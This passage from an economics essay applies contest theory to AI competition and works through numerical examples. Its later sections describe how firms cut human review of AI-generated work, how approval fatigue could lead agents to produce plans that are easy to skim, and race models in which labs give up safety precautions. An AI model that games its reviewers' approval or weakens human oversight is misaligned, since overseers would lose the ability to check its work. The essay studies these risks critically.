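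A limit on attempts changes this. If each firm can make at most k attempts and can go back to its best earlier one, Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that the dissipation rate is:

1 − n·A^(n−1) + (n−1)·A^n

Here A is the chance that all k of a firm's attempts fall short of its standard. As attempts become cheaper, firms raise their standards until they nearly always use all k attempts. A then approaches 1, and the dissipation rate approaches zero. The right-hand columns below come from solving the paper's equations for two firms, a prize of 100 and a limit of ten attempts.

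| Cost per attempt | Attempts per firm, no limit | Total spending, no limit | Attempts per firm, limit of 10 | Total spending, limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 5.7 | 57 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 100 | 9.4 | 1.9 |

With a limit on attempts, the firms keep most of the saving because they cannot spend it all on extra attempts. At a cost of 0.1 per attempt, they keep about 98 of the prize between them. A client could impose such a limit by accepting only a few submissions and testing them itself. A deadline is less reliable, since AI may also make each attempt faster. If attempts become ten times cheaper but ten times as many fit in before the deadline, total spending hardly changes. It is about 16 whether the deadline allows ten attempts at 1 each or 100 at 0.1.

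Ozdenoren and Erkurt also consider firms that each run a team of searchers, set one standard for the whole team and pay for all its attempts. They have workers in mind, but the searchers could also be AI agents. Even with no limit on attempts, two firms with ten searchers each would spend about 53% of the prize in a symmetric equilibrium. With very large teams, the share approaches the 50% spent in the raffle. The share still does not depend on the cost of an attempt. A firm with many searchers sets a lower standard because a higher one would make every searcher's work longer and more expensive.

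### Which assumptions the result needs

The result can also hold when the cost per unit rises with effort. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (Reichel, 2025), cost rises with the square of effort, and the dissipation rate is lower but still does not depend on the level of costs. However, the result does require AI to cut the cost of every amount of effort by the same proportion. Suppose instead that AI halves the cost of the first 20 units, such as routine drafting, while later units, such as meetings with the client, still cost 1. A and B each stay at 25 units, because an extra unit at that point costs the same as before. Each now spends 15 and keeps the full saving of 10.

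The prize must also stay the same. AI could make the contracted work cheaper to do, which would make the contract more valuable to the winner. If V rises from 100 to 120, each firm spends 30 and expects to gain 30, so the two firms together keep half of the increase and spend the other half on competing. A client who can bargain down the price may take some of the increase, in addition to any benefit from the firms' extra effort.

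AI may also change the decisiveness of the contest. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) treats the polishing that authors do to get their papers through peer review as effort in a contest. Generative AI makes polishing easier, but it also makes it easier for reviewers to produce a report without much work, and the intensity of the authors' contest depends on how much effort the reviewers make. In the notation used here, AI could change r as well as c. If longer, smoother bids were harder for a client to tell apart, and r fell from 1 to 0.5, A and B would spend 25 between them instead of 50. If the client instead used AI to compare bids more exactly, both r and their spending would rise.

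Equal access to AI is the assumption most likely to fail, at least for a while. A first adopter keeps its gain until its rival catches up, and the standard theory offers a rough estimate of how long that might take. Suppose A and B compete for a new contract worth 100 every three months, and AI halves the cost of effort for a single fee of 40. While only A has AI, it gains 19.4 on each contract, so it needs three contracts to recover the fee. B loses 13.9 on each contract while it lacks AI, so it should pay the fee as soon as it expects three more contracts. If B adopts AI after two contracts, A has gained 38.9, which is less than the fee, so it is slightly worse off than if AI had never existed. The longer the two expect to compete, the more each will pay to avoid being left behind. A high fee can protect the first adopter, but that protection ends if the price of AI falls.

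In financial markets, the gain may shrink even before every rival has adopted AI. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models institutions that choose between AI and human trading strategies. AI gives a more precise signal about prices, but different AI systems produce similar signals, so each new adopter reduces the signal's value to the others. Institutions keep adopting until the next one would gain nothing after its costs. The result is theoretical, and the gain shrinks because institutions crowd into the same trades, not because they spend more. Even so, the last adopter ends up in much the same position as B.

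Company accounts appear more favourable to firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that outside the technology sector, profit margins shrink early in adoption, then recover and rise. Among technology firms, those with more than minimal adoption have margins about three to four percentage points higher, though the difference is statistically significant at only one level of adoption. The paper acknowledges that firms with the most to gain may have adopted AI more aggressively. Comparing firms by adoption would also show a large gain in the adoption game. When A alone halves its costs, it earns 33.3 more than B before the fee, but 13.9 of that gap is B's loss, and the whole gap disappears once B adopts. Higher margins than before in markets where nearly every firm has adopted AI would be better evidence that firms keep the saving.

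## What moves spending towards or away from the full value of the prize?

An equal fall in every rival's costs leaves total spending unchanged, so if AI changes the dissipation rate, it must do so through some other feature of the contest. Six features matter here: how much a lead counts, how cost rises with effort, how equal the rivals are, whether they see each other's moves, how many battles they fight, and who does the work for them. The examples with firms A and B below follow from the standard theory and are not published findings, and the claims about which way AI shifts each feature are inferences.

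### Decisiveness

With two equal rivals, total outlay rises from 50 at r = 1 to 100, the whole prize, at r = 2, and stays there for higher r. A contest with r = 2 is still far from an all-pay auction, in which the firm that makes more effort always wins. At r = 2, a firm that makes 10% more effort than its rival wins 55% of the time, against 52% at r = 1. For the same lead to win 99% of the time, r would have to be about 48.

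Luck keeps r low. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2018) describes a patent race in which a firm's chance of making the discovery at any given moment is proportional to its investment. If the firms are patient, each one's chance of finishing first equals its share of total investment, as in a raffle, where r is 1. The standard deviation of finishing times in this race is as large as their mean. Suppose finishing times were more regular and followed a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the time until a part fails. If doubling a firm's effort halves its average time, r equals the distribution's shape parameter, and it reaches 2 when the standard deviation falls to 52% of the mean. Making finishing times about half as variable therefore raises two rivals' combined spending from half the prize to all of it.

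Automation could well make the outcome less random. Suppose a client gives each small job to the first firm that sends an acceptable quote. When people prepare the quotes, a long meeting or other work can delay a firm that is usually faster, and it loses the job. Software that drafts and sends quotes without waiting for approval takes nearly the same time on every job, so the firm with the slightly faster system wins most of them. A firm that removes the approval step to gain speed therefore also removes some of the randomness that had limited the value of speed.

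The effect is weaker where the work is uncertain. If two laboratories use AI to look for a new drug, most of the uncertainty is about whether an idea works, and faster agents don't change that. Unreliable agents also keep r low. An agent that fails on one job in five and has to start again finishes at irregular times, however fast it runs.

### How cost rises with effort

The examples so far have assumed that each unit of effort costs the same as the last. Human attention rarely works like that. A team's first hours on a bid are cheap, but later ones mean overtime, tired staff or taking people off other work. Let the cost of effort be cx^k, where k = 1 gives the constant cost used before and k = 2 makes cost rise with the square of effort. With n identical firms, the first-order condition becomes

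V·r(n−1)/(n²x) = k·c·x^(k−1)

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by k gives each firm's outlay, cx^k, and multiplying by n gives the total:

Dissipation rate: r(n−1)/(kn)

Two firms with r = 1 together spend 25% of the prize's value when k = 2 and 50% when k = 1. Replacing scarce attention with compute that a firm can buy in any quantity at a constant price would therefore double their total spending. Because r and k affect spending only through the ratio r/k, a steeper cost curve has the same effect as a less decisive contest. At r = 2, for example, two firms use up the whole prize if k = 1 but half of it if k = 2.

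In practice, a firm would keep its staff and add compute. Suppose that h units of staff effort cost a firm 0.05h², so that 10 units cost 5 and 20 units cost 20. Without AI, A and B each make 15.8 units of effort and spend 12.5. Now let both buy compute at 1 per unit of effort. Each uses staff for the first 10 units and compute for the rest, because further staff effort would cost more than compute. In the new equilibrium, each makes 25 units of effort, spending 5 on the 10 units from staff and 15 on the 15 units from compute. Their combined spending rises from 25 to 40, and each firm's expected gain falls from 37.5 to 30.

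Both firms lose here, even though neither pays an adoption fee and AI doesn't make any unit of effort more expensive. The rising cost of staff time had limited their effort, and compute removes that limit. As in the adoption game, neither firm can safely refuse to use compute. If suppliers ration it so that each extra unit costs more, k rises again and part of the limit returns.

### Unequal rivals

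In the raffle, halving one firm's costs reduced total spending only a little. The reduction is much larger in an all-pay auction. Suppose that A pays c₁ per unit of effort and B pays a higher c₂. As in the all-pay adoption game, A can match the most effort B would ever make, here at a cost of V·c₁/c₂. A expects to keep the rest of the prize and B expects to gain nothing, which leaves:

Expected total outlay: V·c₁/c₂

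If only A has AI and it halves A's cost, total spending falls from 100 to 50. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) gives the strategies behind this result, which it credits to earlier work by Hillman and Riley, and shows that a difference in ability works like a difference in how much the rivals value the prize. A picks an effort at random between 0 and 100. B stays out half the time and otherwise does the same as A. A wins 75% of the contests, and each firm spends 25 on average. If A's cost falls by 90%, B stays out 90% of the time and total spending drops to 10.

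Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used unequal valuations to explain why so few groups compete for political influence, and why those that do spend little compared with what is at stake. The same reasoning can apply when luck still has some effect on who wins. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, reports a proof by José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm that a Tullock contest with r of 2 or more has an equilibrium with these same expected outlays.

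With more than two firms, total spending depends only on the two with the lowest costs. If A alone has the best AI, adding ten more firms with B's costs leaves expected outlay at 50. But if one of those firms gets the same AI as A, the total returns to 100, and the remaining firms stay out. Baye and colleagues prove that two equally strong leaders are enough for full dissipation, however many weaker rivals there are. Two companies with frontier systems could therefore use up the whole prize even in a very unequal market where everyone else lags behind.

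The results above assume that each rival knows exactly what the prize is worth to the other. Kirkegaard finds that if each knows only its own valuation and the rivals start out equal, a slight increase in how much one is likely to value the prize makes both spend more, even when the uncertainty is tiny. When the advantage is a lower cost instead, as with AI, his formulas imply that a small advantage makes both firms exert more effort but hardly changes their total spending. Only a large advantage reduces that spending. Unequal access to AI is therefore most likely to save resources when the gap is wide and both sides know it.

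### Moving in sequence

Firms often see what their rivals have committed before deciding what to spend. Hinnosaar studied this for identical rivals with r = 1 who each move once. With two rivals, the order of moves makes no difference. If A moves first and spends 25, B's best reply is 25, and that reply barely changes if A spends slightly more or less, so A gains nothing from moving first.

With three rivals, the order in which they move starts to matter. Hinnosaar's method solves the game by starting from total outlay. The usual method works out what the last firm would do in every situation, then the one before it, and so on, but its equations soon become unmanageable. Let X be total outlay as a share of the prize. If the last firm made its best choice, the two before it must have spent X² between them. If the second firm did too, the first must have spent X²(2X − 1). Adding the first firm's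 best choice gives 6X² − 6X + 1 = 0, and the solution that fits is X = 0.789.

With a prize of 100, the three firms spend 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7, for a total of 78.9. If they moved at the same time, each would spend 22.2, for a total of 66.7. The first firm spends more to discourage the others. Their combined spending falls, but by less than the first firm adds, so the total rises. The first firm does best of the three, but its expected gain is 9.6, less than the 11.1 each firm would expect if none could see the others' spending.

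| Number of rivals | Total if they move together | Total if they move in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 75 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 95.9 |

It would take 24 firms choosing at the same time to spend as much as five choosing in sequence. Hinnosaar concludes that 5 to 10 rivals in sequence come very close to spending the full value of the prize, which otherwise requires a large number of rivals, free entry or a more decisive contest. The effect is smaller when firms see only some of their rivals' spending. With three firms, the total is 75 whether one firm reveals its spending before the other two choose or two firms choose first and the third sees what they spent.

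The result depends on early spending being visible and hard to reverse. Data centres fit fairly well, since competitors can see them going up and the owner can't easily get the money back. The number of agents a firm runs on a bid doesn't fit, because outsiders can't see it and the firm can change it within minutes. If AI tools make it easier to track what rivals have built or released, the contest becomes more sequential. But if they also let every firm keep revising its effort until the last moment, the early mover can no longer discourage rivals, and the theorem no longer applies.

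There is some evidence that how much contestants can see of one another matters, but it doesn't settle whether total effort rises or falls. In a 2017 study of prediction contests by Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall, cited by Hinnosaar, giving contestants more information about one another reduced overall participation but improved the best results.

### A series of battles

Many rivalries consist of several battles, and the prize goes to whoever does best over the series. Suppose A and B compete in a best-of-three contest for 100, where each battle is a raffle. If they reach the third battle, each spends 25 and expects to gain 25. Suppose A has won the first. Winning the second would give A 100 instead of the 25 it expects from a third battle, so A has 75 at stake. A win for B would only take it to the third battle, so B has 25 at stake. A spends about 14, B spends less than 5, and A wins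 the second battle three times in four.

The trailing firm spends less because it has less to win, and the leader can then spend less too. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Over the whole contest, the two firms spend 64 on average, compared with 50 in a single battle. Making the series longer doesn't raise the total further. In a best-of-five contest, it is again about 64.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that two rivals cannot use up the whole prize in any contest that could end after a finite number of battles. Making the contest longer often doesn't bring their total spending arbitrarily close to the full prize either. In a best-of contest, or a tug-of-war where a rival must get a certain number of wins ahead, the total stays below a fixed fraction of the prize however long the contest is made. In both, only the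 number of wins counts, not their order, so a lucky early win is worth as much as a later one and its effect never fades.

Firms spend more when the wins must be consecutive. If a firm has to win three battles in a row, so that one defeat erases its progress, A and B spend 78 on average, compared with 64 when any three wins are enough. As the required run gets longer, total spending approaches the full prize.

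Deng and colleagues call the general condition for total spending to come close to the value of the prize "transient dominance". Before the contest ends, each rival must almost certainly reach a point where it expects to gain almost nothing. For example, if the prize is worth 100 and there is at least a 99% chance that both A and B will at some stage expect to gain no more than 1, their expected total spending is above 96. Spending cannot come close to the full prize unless this condition holds. A firm that is behind keeps competing because it may soon be ahead, and the leader keeps spending because its lead is not secure.

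In one paper's model of emerging technologies, a change in technology or taste occasionally lets a challenger fight for the incumbent firm's place. The incumbent has a strong advantage in each fight, and the firm that holds the position at the end takes the prize. With many rounds and a large enough advantage, spending approaches the full value of the prize, because the incumbent will almost certainly lose its place at some point. The paper's examples of leaders that lost their position this way include Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster, but it does not test the model on data.

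AI competition has features of both kinds. If each new generation of models lets a lagging firm catch up with the leader, no lead is safe and firms keep spending. If a leader's customers give it data, revenue and integrations that carry over to the next generation, early wins accumulate and the other firms become discouraged. Frequent model releases can therefore lead to full dissipation only if each release also gives lagging firms a chance to overtake the leader.

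### Hired delegates

People often compete through others, such as lawyers, lobbyists or researchers. Wärneryd (2000), in *In Defense of Lawyers*, found that both clients in a two-sided contest such as a lawsuit would prefer a rule that forced them to act through agents whose effort they cannot observe. The benefit doesn't come from using the agent to make a threat or commitment, and it remains even if clients can secretly renegotiate with their lawyers.

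Baik and Kim (2014), in *Contests with Bilateral Delegation*, give figures for a similar contest. Each client promises its delegate a share of the prize for winning and nothing for losing. The delegate then decides how hard to work and bears the cost. For two clients with equal stakes and r = 1, the equilibrium share is one third. If the prize is 100, each delegate competes for 33.3 and spends 8.3. Together they spend 16.7, compared with 50 if the clients had competed in person. Each client expects to gain 33.3 instead of 25, and each delegate earns 8.3 on average after costs.

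A client could make its delegate work harder by offering a larger share, but it would keep less after a win. If one client raised the share to a half while the other delegate's effort stayed the same, its chance of winning would rise to 59%, but its expected gain would fall to 29.6. Both clients therefore hold back. They do so because they cannot buy effort at cost and can only get it by giving away part of the prize. Baik and Kim find that when clients have equal stakes, it makes no difference whether each side can see the other's contract.

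The restraint may also hold where the highest effort always wins. Baik's *Equilibrium contingent compensation in contests with delegation* describes a 2004 study by Konrad, Peters and Wärneryd of an all-pay auction in which two buyers could each hire someone to bid for them. Both hired someone, and both ended up better off.

Evidence from real disputes is less favourable to lawyers. Ashenfelter and Bloom estimated the incentives that parties face in several settings and found that they resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side hires a lawyer hoping to exploit the other and fearing exploitation if it doesn't. They did not test whether the parties act on these incentives. Their study was the basis for *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013). The findings are compatible with Wärneryd's because he compares compulsory delegation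 with no delegation, whereas Ashenfelter and Bloom look at parties who can choose to hire a lawyer to gain an advantage over an opponent without one. *Delegation with multiple instruments in a rent-seeking contest* (2007) finds that a larger prize can make hiring a delegate either more or less attractive.

An AI agent might remove the restraint altogether. Baik uses Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai's distinction between incentive delegation, where the client offers a reward and the delegate chooses its own effort, and instructive delegation, where the client gives orders and the delegate follows them. Hiring a lawyer who is paid by results is incentive delegation. Using an AI agent that runs as many searches or drafts as its user specifies, and charges for the compute, is closer to instructive delegation. The user then chooses how much effort to make and pays for it, as if competing in person.

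The standard theory suggests what would happen with AI agents, though this is an inference that no study cited here has tested. Suppose A replaces its lawyer with an AI agent that puts in the effort A tells it to, and B knows this but keeps its own lawyer. Suppose also that the agent is no better than a lawyer and costs the same per unit of effort.

| Who acts for A and B | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | Total outlay |
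|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, lawyer | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| AI agent, lawyer | 44.4 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| AI agent, AI agent | 25 | 25 | 50 |

B raises its lawyer's share to a half but still wins only a third of the time. Each client does better with an AI agent whatever the other does, but when both have one, each ends up with 25 instead of the 33.3 they would get if both used human lawyers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is why Wärneryd's clients would want human representation to be compulsory.

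Whether AI delegation moves spending towards the full value of the prize depends on the contract as much as on the technology. If a law firm uses AI but still takes a third of the winnings, the firm decides how much to spend and has the same reason as before to hold back. An AI supplier that charges only for successful results would be in the same position. Some restraint could also remain if users cannot tell how much useful work an agent has done, or if agents depart from their instructions. Restraint is most likely to disappear where clients pay by the unit for effort they can specify and check.

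### The six conditions compared

The table gives expected total outlay for a prize of 100, with two rivals unless stated otherwise. Each row changes one condition and holds the others fixed, so the effects cannot simply be added.

| Condition | Lower spending | Higher spending | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | r = 1: 50 | r = 2 or more: 100 | Raises spending if it makes timing more regular |
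| Cost curve | Cost rises with the square of effort: 25 | Constant unit cost: 50 | Raises spending if compute replaces scarce attention |
| Equality, in an all-pay auction | One rival has half the other's cost: 50 | Equal costs: 100 | Lowers spending while only one firm has the best systems |
| Order of moves, three rivals | All move together: 67 | Each sees earlier moves: 79 | Raises spending if commitments are visible and lasting |
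| Series of battles | Any three wins: 64 | Three wins in a row: 78 | Depends on whether new models overturn old leads |
| Delegates | Paid a share of the prize: 17 | Follow instructions at cost: 50 | Raises spending if AI agents replace people paid by results |

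## What happens when rivals compete by cutting human review?

A firm that buys compute pays for all of it, but when a firm cuts human review to gain speed, the main downside is added risk, much of which may fall on its clients and the public. Firms that compete this way can together lose half the prize's value while society loses twice the prize's value.

### Speed paid for in risk

Suppose that A and B compete only by removing human review. A unit of effort is now a unit of speed that a firm gains by letting its AI systems act unchecked. Each unit causes an expected harm of ℓ, and the firm bears a share s of it through repairs, refunds and lost reputation. A unit of effort therefore costs the firm sℓ, which replaces c in the earlier formula for effort:

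x = r(n−1)V/(n²sℓ)

Multiplying by sℓ gives what each firm loses, and multiplying by ℓ gives the harm it causes. Adding up over the n firms gives:

Private losses: r(n−1)V/n

Social loss: r(n−1)V/(ns)

The firms' own losses are the same as in the ordinary contest, and the social loss is those losses divided by s, the share of the harm that each firm bears. With two rivals, r = 1, V = 100 and s = 0.25, each firm causes harm of 100 and bears 25 of it. The firms lose 50 in total, and the social loss is 200. People outside the contest bear the other 150. This result and the variations below are derived from the standard theory and are not published findings.

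| Borne share (s) | Private losses, 2 rivals | Social loss, 2 rivals | Private losses, 10 rivals | Social loss, 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 200 | 90 | 360 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 500 | 90 | 900 |

The firms gain nothing from passing harm on to others. With two rivals, each expects to gain 25 in every row of the table, because a lower s, like any equal fall in their costs, only leads both to put in more effort. The harm per unit, ℓ, doesn't affect their expected gain either. If a better AI system halves ℓ, each firm removes twice as much review, and the total harm stays the same.

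Firms can still choose to spend nothing, so their own losses don't exceed the prize on average, but the client and the public can't opt out of their losses. When private losses reach their ceiling of 100, the social loss is 100/s, or 400 if s is 0.25. The social loss exceeds the prize whenever s is smaller than the dissipation rate, which in a raffle means any s below 0.5 with two rivals or below 0.9 with ten.

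Some of the harm may also fall on the other firm. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, analyse two-player raffles in which one player's effort can help or hurt the other. Their formula implies that if the rival's effort hurts a player equally whether that player wins or loses, the harm doesn't change either player's effort. Suppose half of the harm that each firm causes falls on the other, perhaps because one contractor's faulty software makes clients distrust them both. Each firm then bears 25 from its own cuts and 50 from its rival's, but wins only 50 on average, so it loses 25 overall. Withdrawing would be worse, since the firm would give up its chance of winning and still bear the 50. Even the firms' own losses, now 150 in total, exceed the prize.

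Chowdhury and Sheremeta also discuss a 1995 model by Stergios Skaperdas and Li Gan in which the loser goes bankrupt and pays nothing. When effort costs 1 per unit, this raises each player's effort from a quarter of the prize to a third. If A and B competed by cutting review on those terms, with s still at 0.25 for the winner, each would cause harm of 133, for a total of 267. The winner would bear 33 of this and the loser none. If the loser instead pays nothing because the client never uses its software, the firms cut just as much review, but only the winner's cuts do harm, so the social loss falls to 133.

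### What limits the harm

Carefully checked work also wins contracts, but the formula gives a firm that keeps all its review no chance against one that cuts. Suppose instead that each firm has 60 units of effective speed with full review, and that ℓ is 1. Each still wants 100 units in total, so it removes only 40 units of review. The social loss is 80 instead of 200, and the firms bear 20 of it.

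With this head start, a safer AI system can increase the total harm, because the risk gives firms less reason to hold back. If ℓ falls to 0.5, each firm wants 200 units of speed and removes 140 units of review. Each unit removed does half as much harm as before, but the harm per firm rises from 40 to 70.

This can happen only while firms have review left to remove. If each firm started with only 40 units, both would remove all of them at either value of ℓ, so halving ℓ would halve the social loss from 80 to 40. Safer systems therefore reduce the loss most where firms have no review left to cut, and may not reduce it at all where firms still have plenty.

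Harm may also rise faster than autonomy, because a firm will probably drop checks on routine formatting before it drops checks on payments or security. If harm rises with the square of the speed gained, and there is no head start, the two firms' private losses fall to 25 and the social loss to 100. A firm's share of the harm may not stay constant, though. A small firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it bears a smaller fraction of very large harms and has less reason to stop cutting review.

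Some review is wasteful. If a second reviewer never catches anything the first one missed, removing the second review does no harm and frees that reviewer's time. Suppose this is true of the first 30 of the 100 units of review that each firm removes. Only removing the other 70 does harm, so the social loss is 140 instead of 200, minus the value of the time saved.

Finally, firms can compete by buying compute as well as by cutting review, and the share of the loss they bear affects which they choose. Suppose there is no head start and each firm has 40 units of review to remove. Each unit removed causes a loss ℓ of 1, of which the firm bears a share s of 0.25, and compute costs 0.5 per unit of speed. If both firms kept their review, each would buy 50 units of compute for 25. But removing review costs a firm only 0.25 per unit, so each removes all 40 units first and then buys 10 units of compute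 for 5. They reach the same speed as before, and their combined private outlay falls from 50 to 30. But the social loss rises from 50 to 90, because removing review causes twice as much loss per unit of speed as buying compute.

### When one rival's choice endangers everyone

The derivation above adds up the rivals' harms. Some risks depend instead on whichever rival gives its AI the most autonomy. Suppose a client will stop buying AI-written software from anyone after the first serious failure, and nobody knows how much autonomy would cause one. B's caution then does little good if A is reckless.

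The working paper *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses a contest of this kind, using one of the few models that combine a Tullock contest with a choice about how far to restrict AI. It opens with the Manhattan Project physicists, who wondered in 1942 whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere but also feared that Germany would build one first. In the model, each player chooses a level x for its technology, which for AI measures what the system may do independently. If the highest x passes an unknown threshold, a catastrophe follows and every player suffers the same loss. Otherwise the players use their technologies against each other, and a higher x gives a better chance of winning under Tullock's rule.

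Let m be the highest level chosen and F(m) the probability that it causes a catastrophe. If player i values winning at π_i and the loss from a catastrophe at 1, its expected payoff is:

[1 − F(m)] · p_i · π_i − F(m)

Suppose A allows its system 30 units of autonomy and B allows 50. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the highest level, B's 50. A can move up to 50 without adding to that risk, and each increase improves its chance of winning, so A will not stay at 30. The same reasoning applies to any player below the highest level. All players therefore choose the same level in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one where players don't choose at random. This is true even if A fears a catastrophe far more than B does, because A's restraint would not make one less likely.

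The shared level is stable as long as the player who most wants to win gains nothing by moving above it. That player has the most to gain from moving up, and nobody gains by moving down. Having no restraint at all is also always an equilibrium. Polborn uses Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium available, and notes that they would do so if they moved one after another.

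Even the safest equilibrium can be dangerous. In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to x, and each player would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning. With a prize of 100, each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe for two players when r is 3, and 42% when r is 30. At 6.7%, each player has an expected gain of about 47 from the prize and an expected loss of about 67 from catastrophe, for a net loss of about 20. If it stopped competing while the other continued, its expected loss would be the full 67. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that firms in a large enough market race for a prize with negative expected value.

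In Polborn's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7% to 2.6% when there are ten firms instead of two. Polborn proves that two is the worst case as long as no firm values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. In the borne-share derivation, however, ten firms cause more harm than two. Each firm cuts less when it has more rivals in both models, because both contain the term (n−1)/n², which shrinks as the number of firms, n, grows. The borne-share derivation adds up the harm from every firm, and the larger number of firms more than offsets the smaller cuts. In Polborn's model, the risk depends only on the highest level of cutting, so the number of firms doesn't add to it.

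The players choose exactly the same level of x partly because they can give up restraint for free. If a higher x also costs money, Polborn expects players with similar stakes to still choose the same level, but one with much less to win may choose a lower level. The same should be true if a firm has to pay for the everyday mistakes that its reduced review misses.

### Evidence from software development

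Researchers can best observe review under pressure in software, because most code changes leave a record of who checked them. A developer proposes a change in a "pull request", and traditionally a colleague reads it before it merges into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

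Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level by April 2026. (The main estimate of AI's own contribution is lower, at about 1.5 times.) The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, and review changed a great deal:

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
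| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

Because volume also grew, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose much faster than their share did. If the changes in volume and review share started from about the same point, that number rose about ninefold. Yet He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly.

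Much of the lost review may have been wasteful, or automated review may have replaced it well enough, so that ℓ was small. The data cannot establish this. As He and colleagues point out, the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the review that decides what merges has become lenient or automated. Reversal counts leave out security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They are also a poor guide to harm that falls on the company's customers, which matters most when s is low. The paper concludes that quality did not suddenly drop, but it does not rule out slower damage.

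Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Among pull requests with no detectable AI use from regular contributors and other ordinary accounts, the share that a person reviewed held steady at about 80%. But by June 2026, reviewers were writing 46% as many comments per line of code as in early 2024, and 36% as many where there were signs of AI use. Fewer comments could mean less attention or cleaner code, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive. Still, it shows how a firm could keep a rule that someone must review every change while the reviews become less thorough.

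Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why users might pay less attention to agents' work even if nobody decides that they should. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes "approval fatigue", and its user stops looking closely at what it proposes. Long reliance on automation also weakens the skills people need to notice mistakes. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agents learn to produce plans that are easy to skim.

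This is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It draws on decades of research into automation, but some of its evidence about AI comes from essay writing or from users' own accounts, and nobody has measured the feedback loop in working agents. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan with many steps as it runs.

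Fatigue would also make it easier for firms to compete by cutting review. Once a reviewer approves everything, removing that reviewer adds almost no harm, and the firm loses almost nothing by doing it. The harm came earlier, when the review stopped working, and the firm may not have noticed. Competition could then lead firms to remove reviewers whom fatigue had already made ineffective, although none of these papers tests that sequence.

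### Is rivalry the cause?

Neither He and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues show that firms cut review because their rivals did. The software company that He and colleagues studied was responding to a target set by its own management. Management may have had competitors in mind, but the study has no data on them and covers only one firm. The simplest explanation for the figures is that developers produced code faster than their colleagues could read it. Mitchell and colleagues identify human attention and the design of AI agents as the causes, and these would also operate in a monopoly or a government office. Bodkin and colleagues say that competition might lead AI companies to weaken the audits proposed in their paper, and that it also puts pressure on these companies to improve safety, but they test neither claim.

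A firm without rivals can still have reason to cut review, because reviewers cost money. Suppose a unit of review costs 0.3 in staff time and prevents an expected harm of 1, of which the firm would bear 0.25. The firm saves 0.05 by dropping it, but society loses 0.7. This is an ordinary case of a firm ignoring harm to others, so one would expect thinner review with or without rivalry.

The software study does support one part of the contest account, that human review takes time a firm could save. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones, and late in the study the company began approving some pull requests automatically. To test whether rivalry adds to the pressure to cut review, researchers could compare contested and uncontested work within one firm, where the staff, tools and wages are the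 same. If A cut more review on a bid against a close rival than on similarly risky software for its own use, cheaper staffing and tired reviewers would not easily explain the difference.

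## What do contest models of AI laboratories and states find?

The software studies could not show whether rivalry makes firms cut review. Models of AI races assume rivalry and derive its consequences. In most of them, laboratories or states take more risk than they would choose together. The models differ on when restraint can last, and few include what the rivals spend.

### Two early models

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the first formal models of an AI race in 2016. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) summarises it before presenting its own model. In the 2016 model, several teams race to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle all kinds of problems about as well as a person. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses only its level of safety precautions, from 0 to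 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its precautions determine whether the AGI is safe.

Suppose team A's capability is 0.7 and team B's is 0.4, both know this, and B would risk anything to avoid losing. B can score 0.4 by taking no precautions, so A can take precautions of just under 0.3 and still win. If that means a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, a prize of 100 is worth only 30 to A on average. If B's capability were 0.65, A would have to keep its precautions below 0.05. The race works like an auction in which teams bid by giving up safety instead of money. Only the winner's missing precautions do any harm, because the loser never finishes its system.

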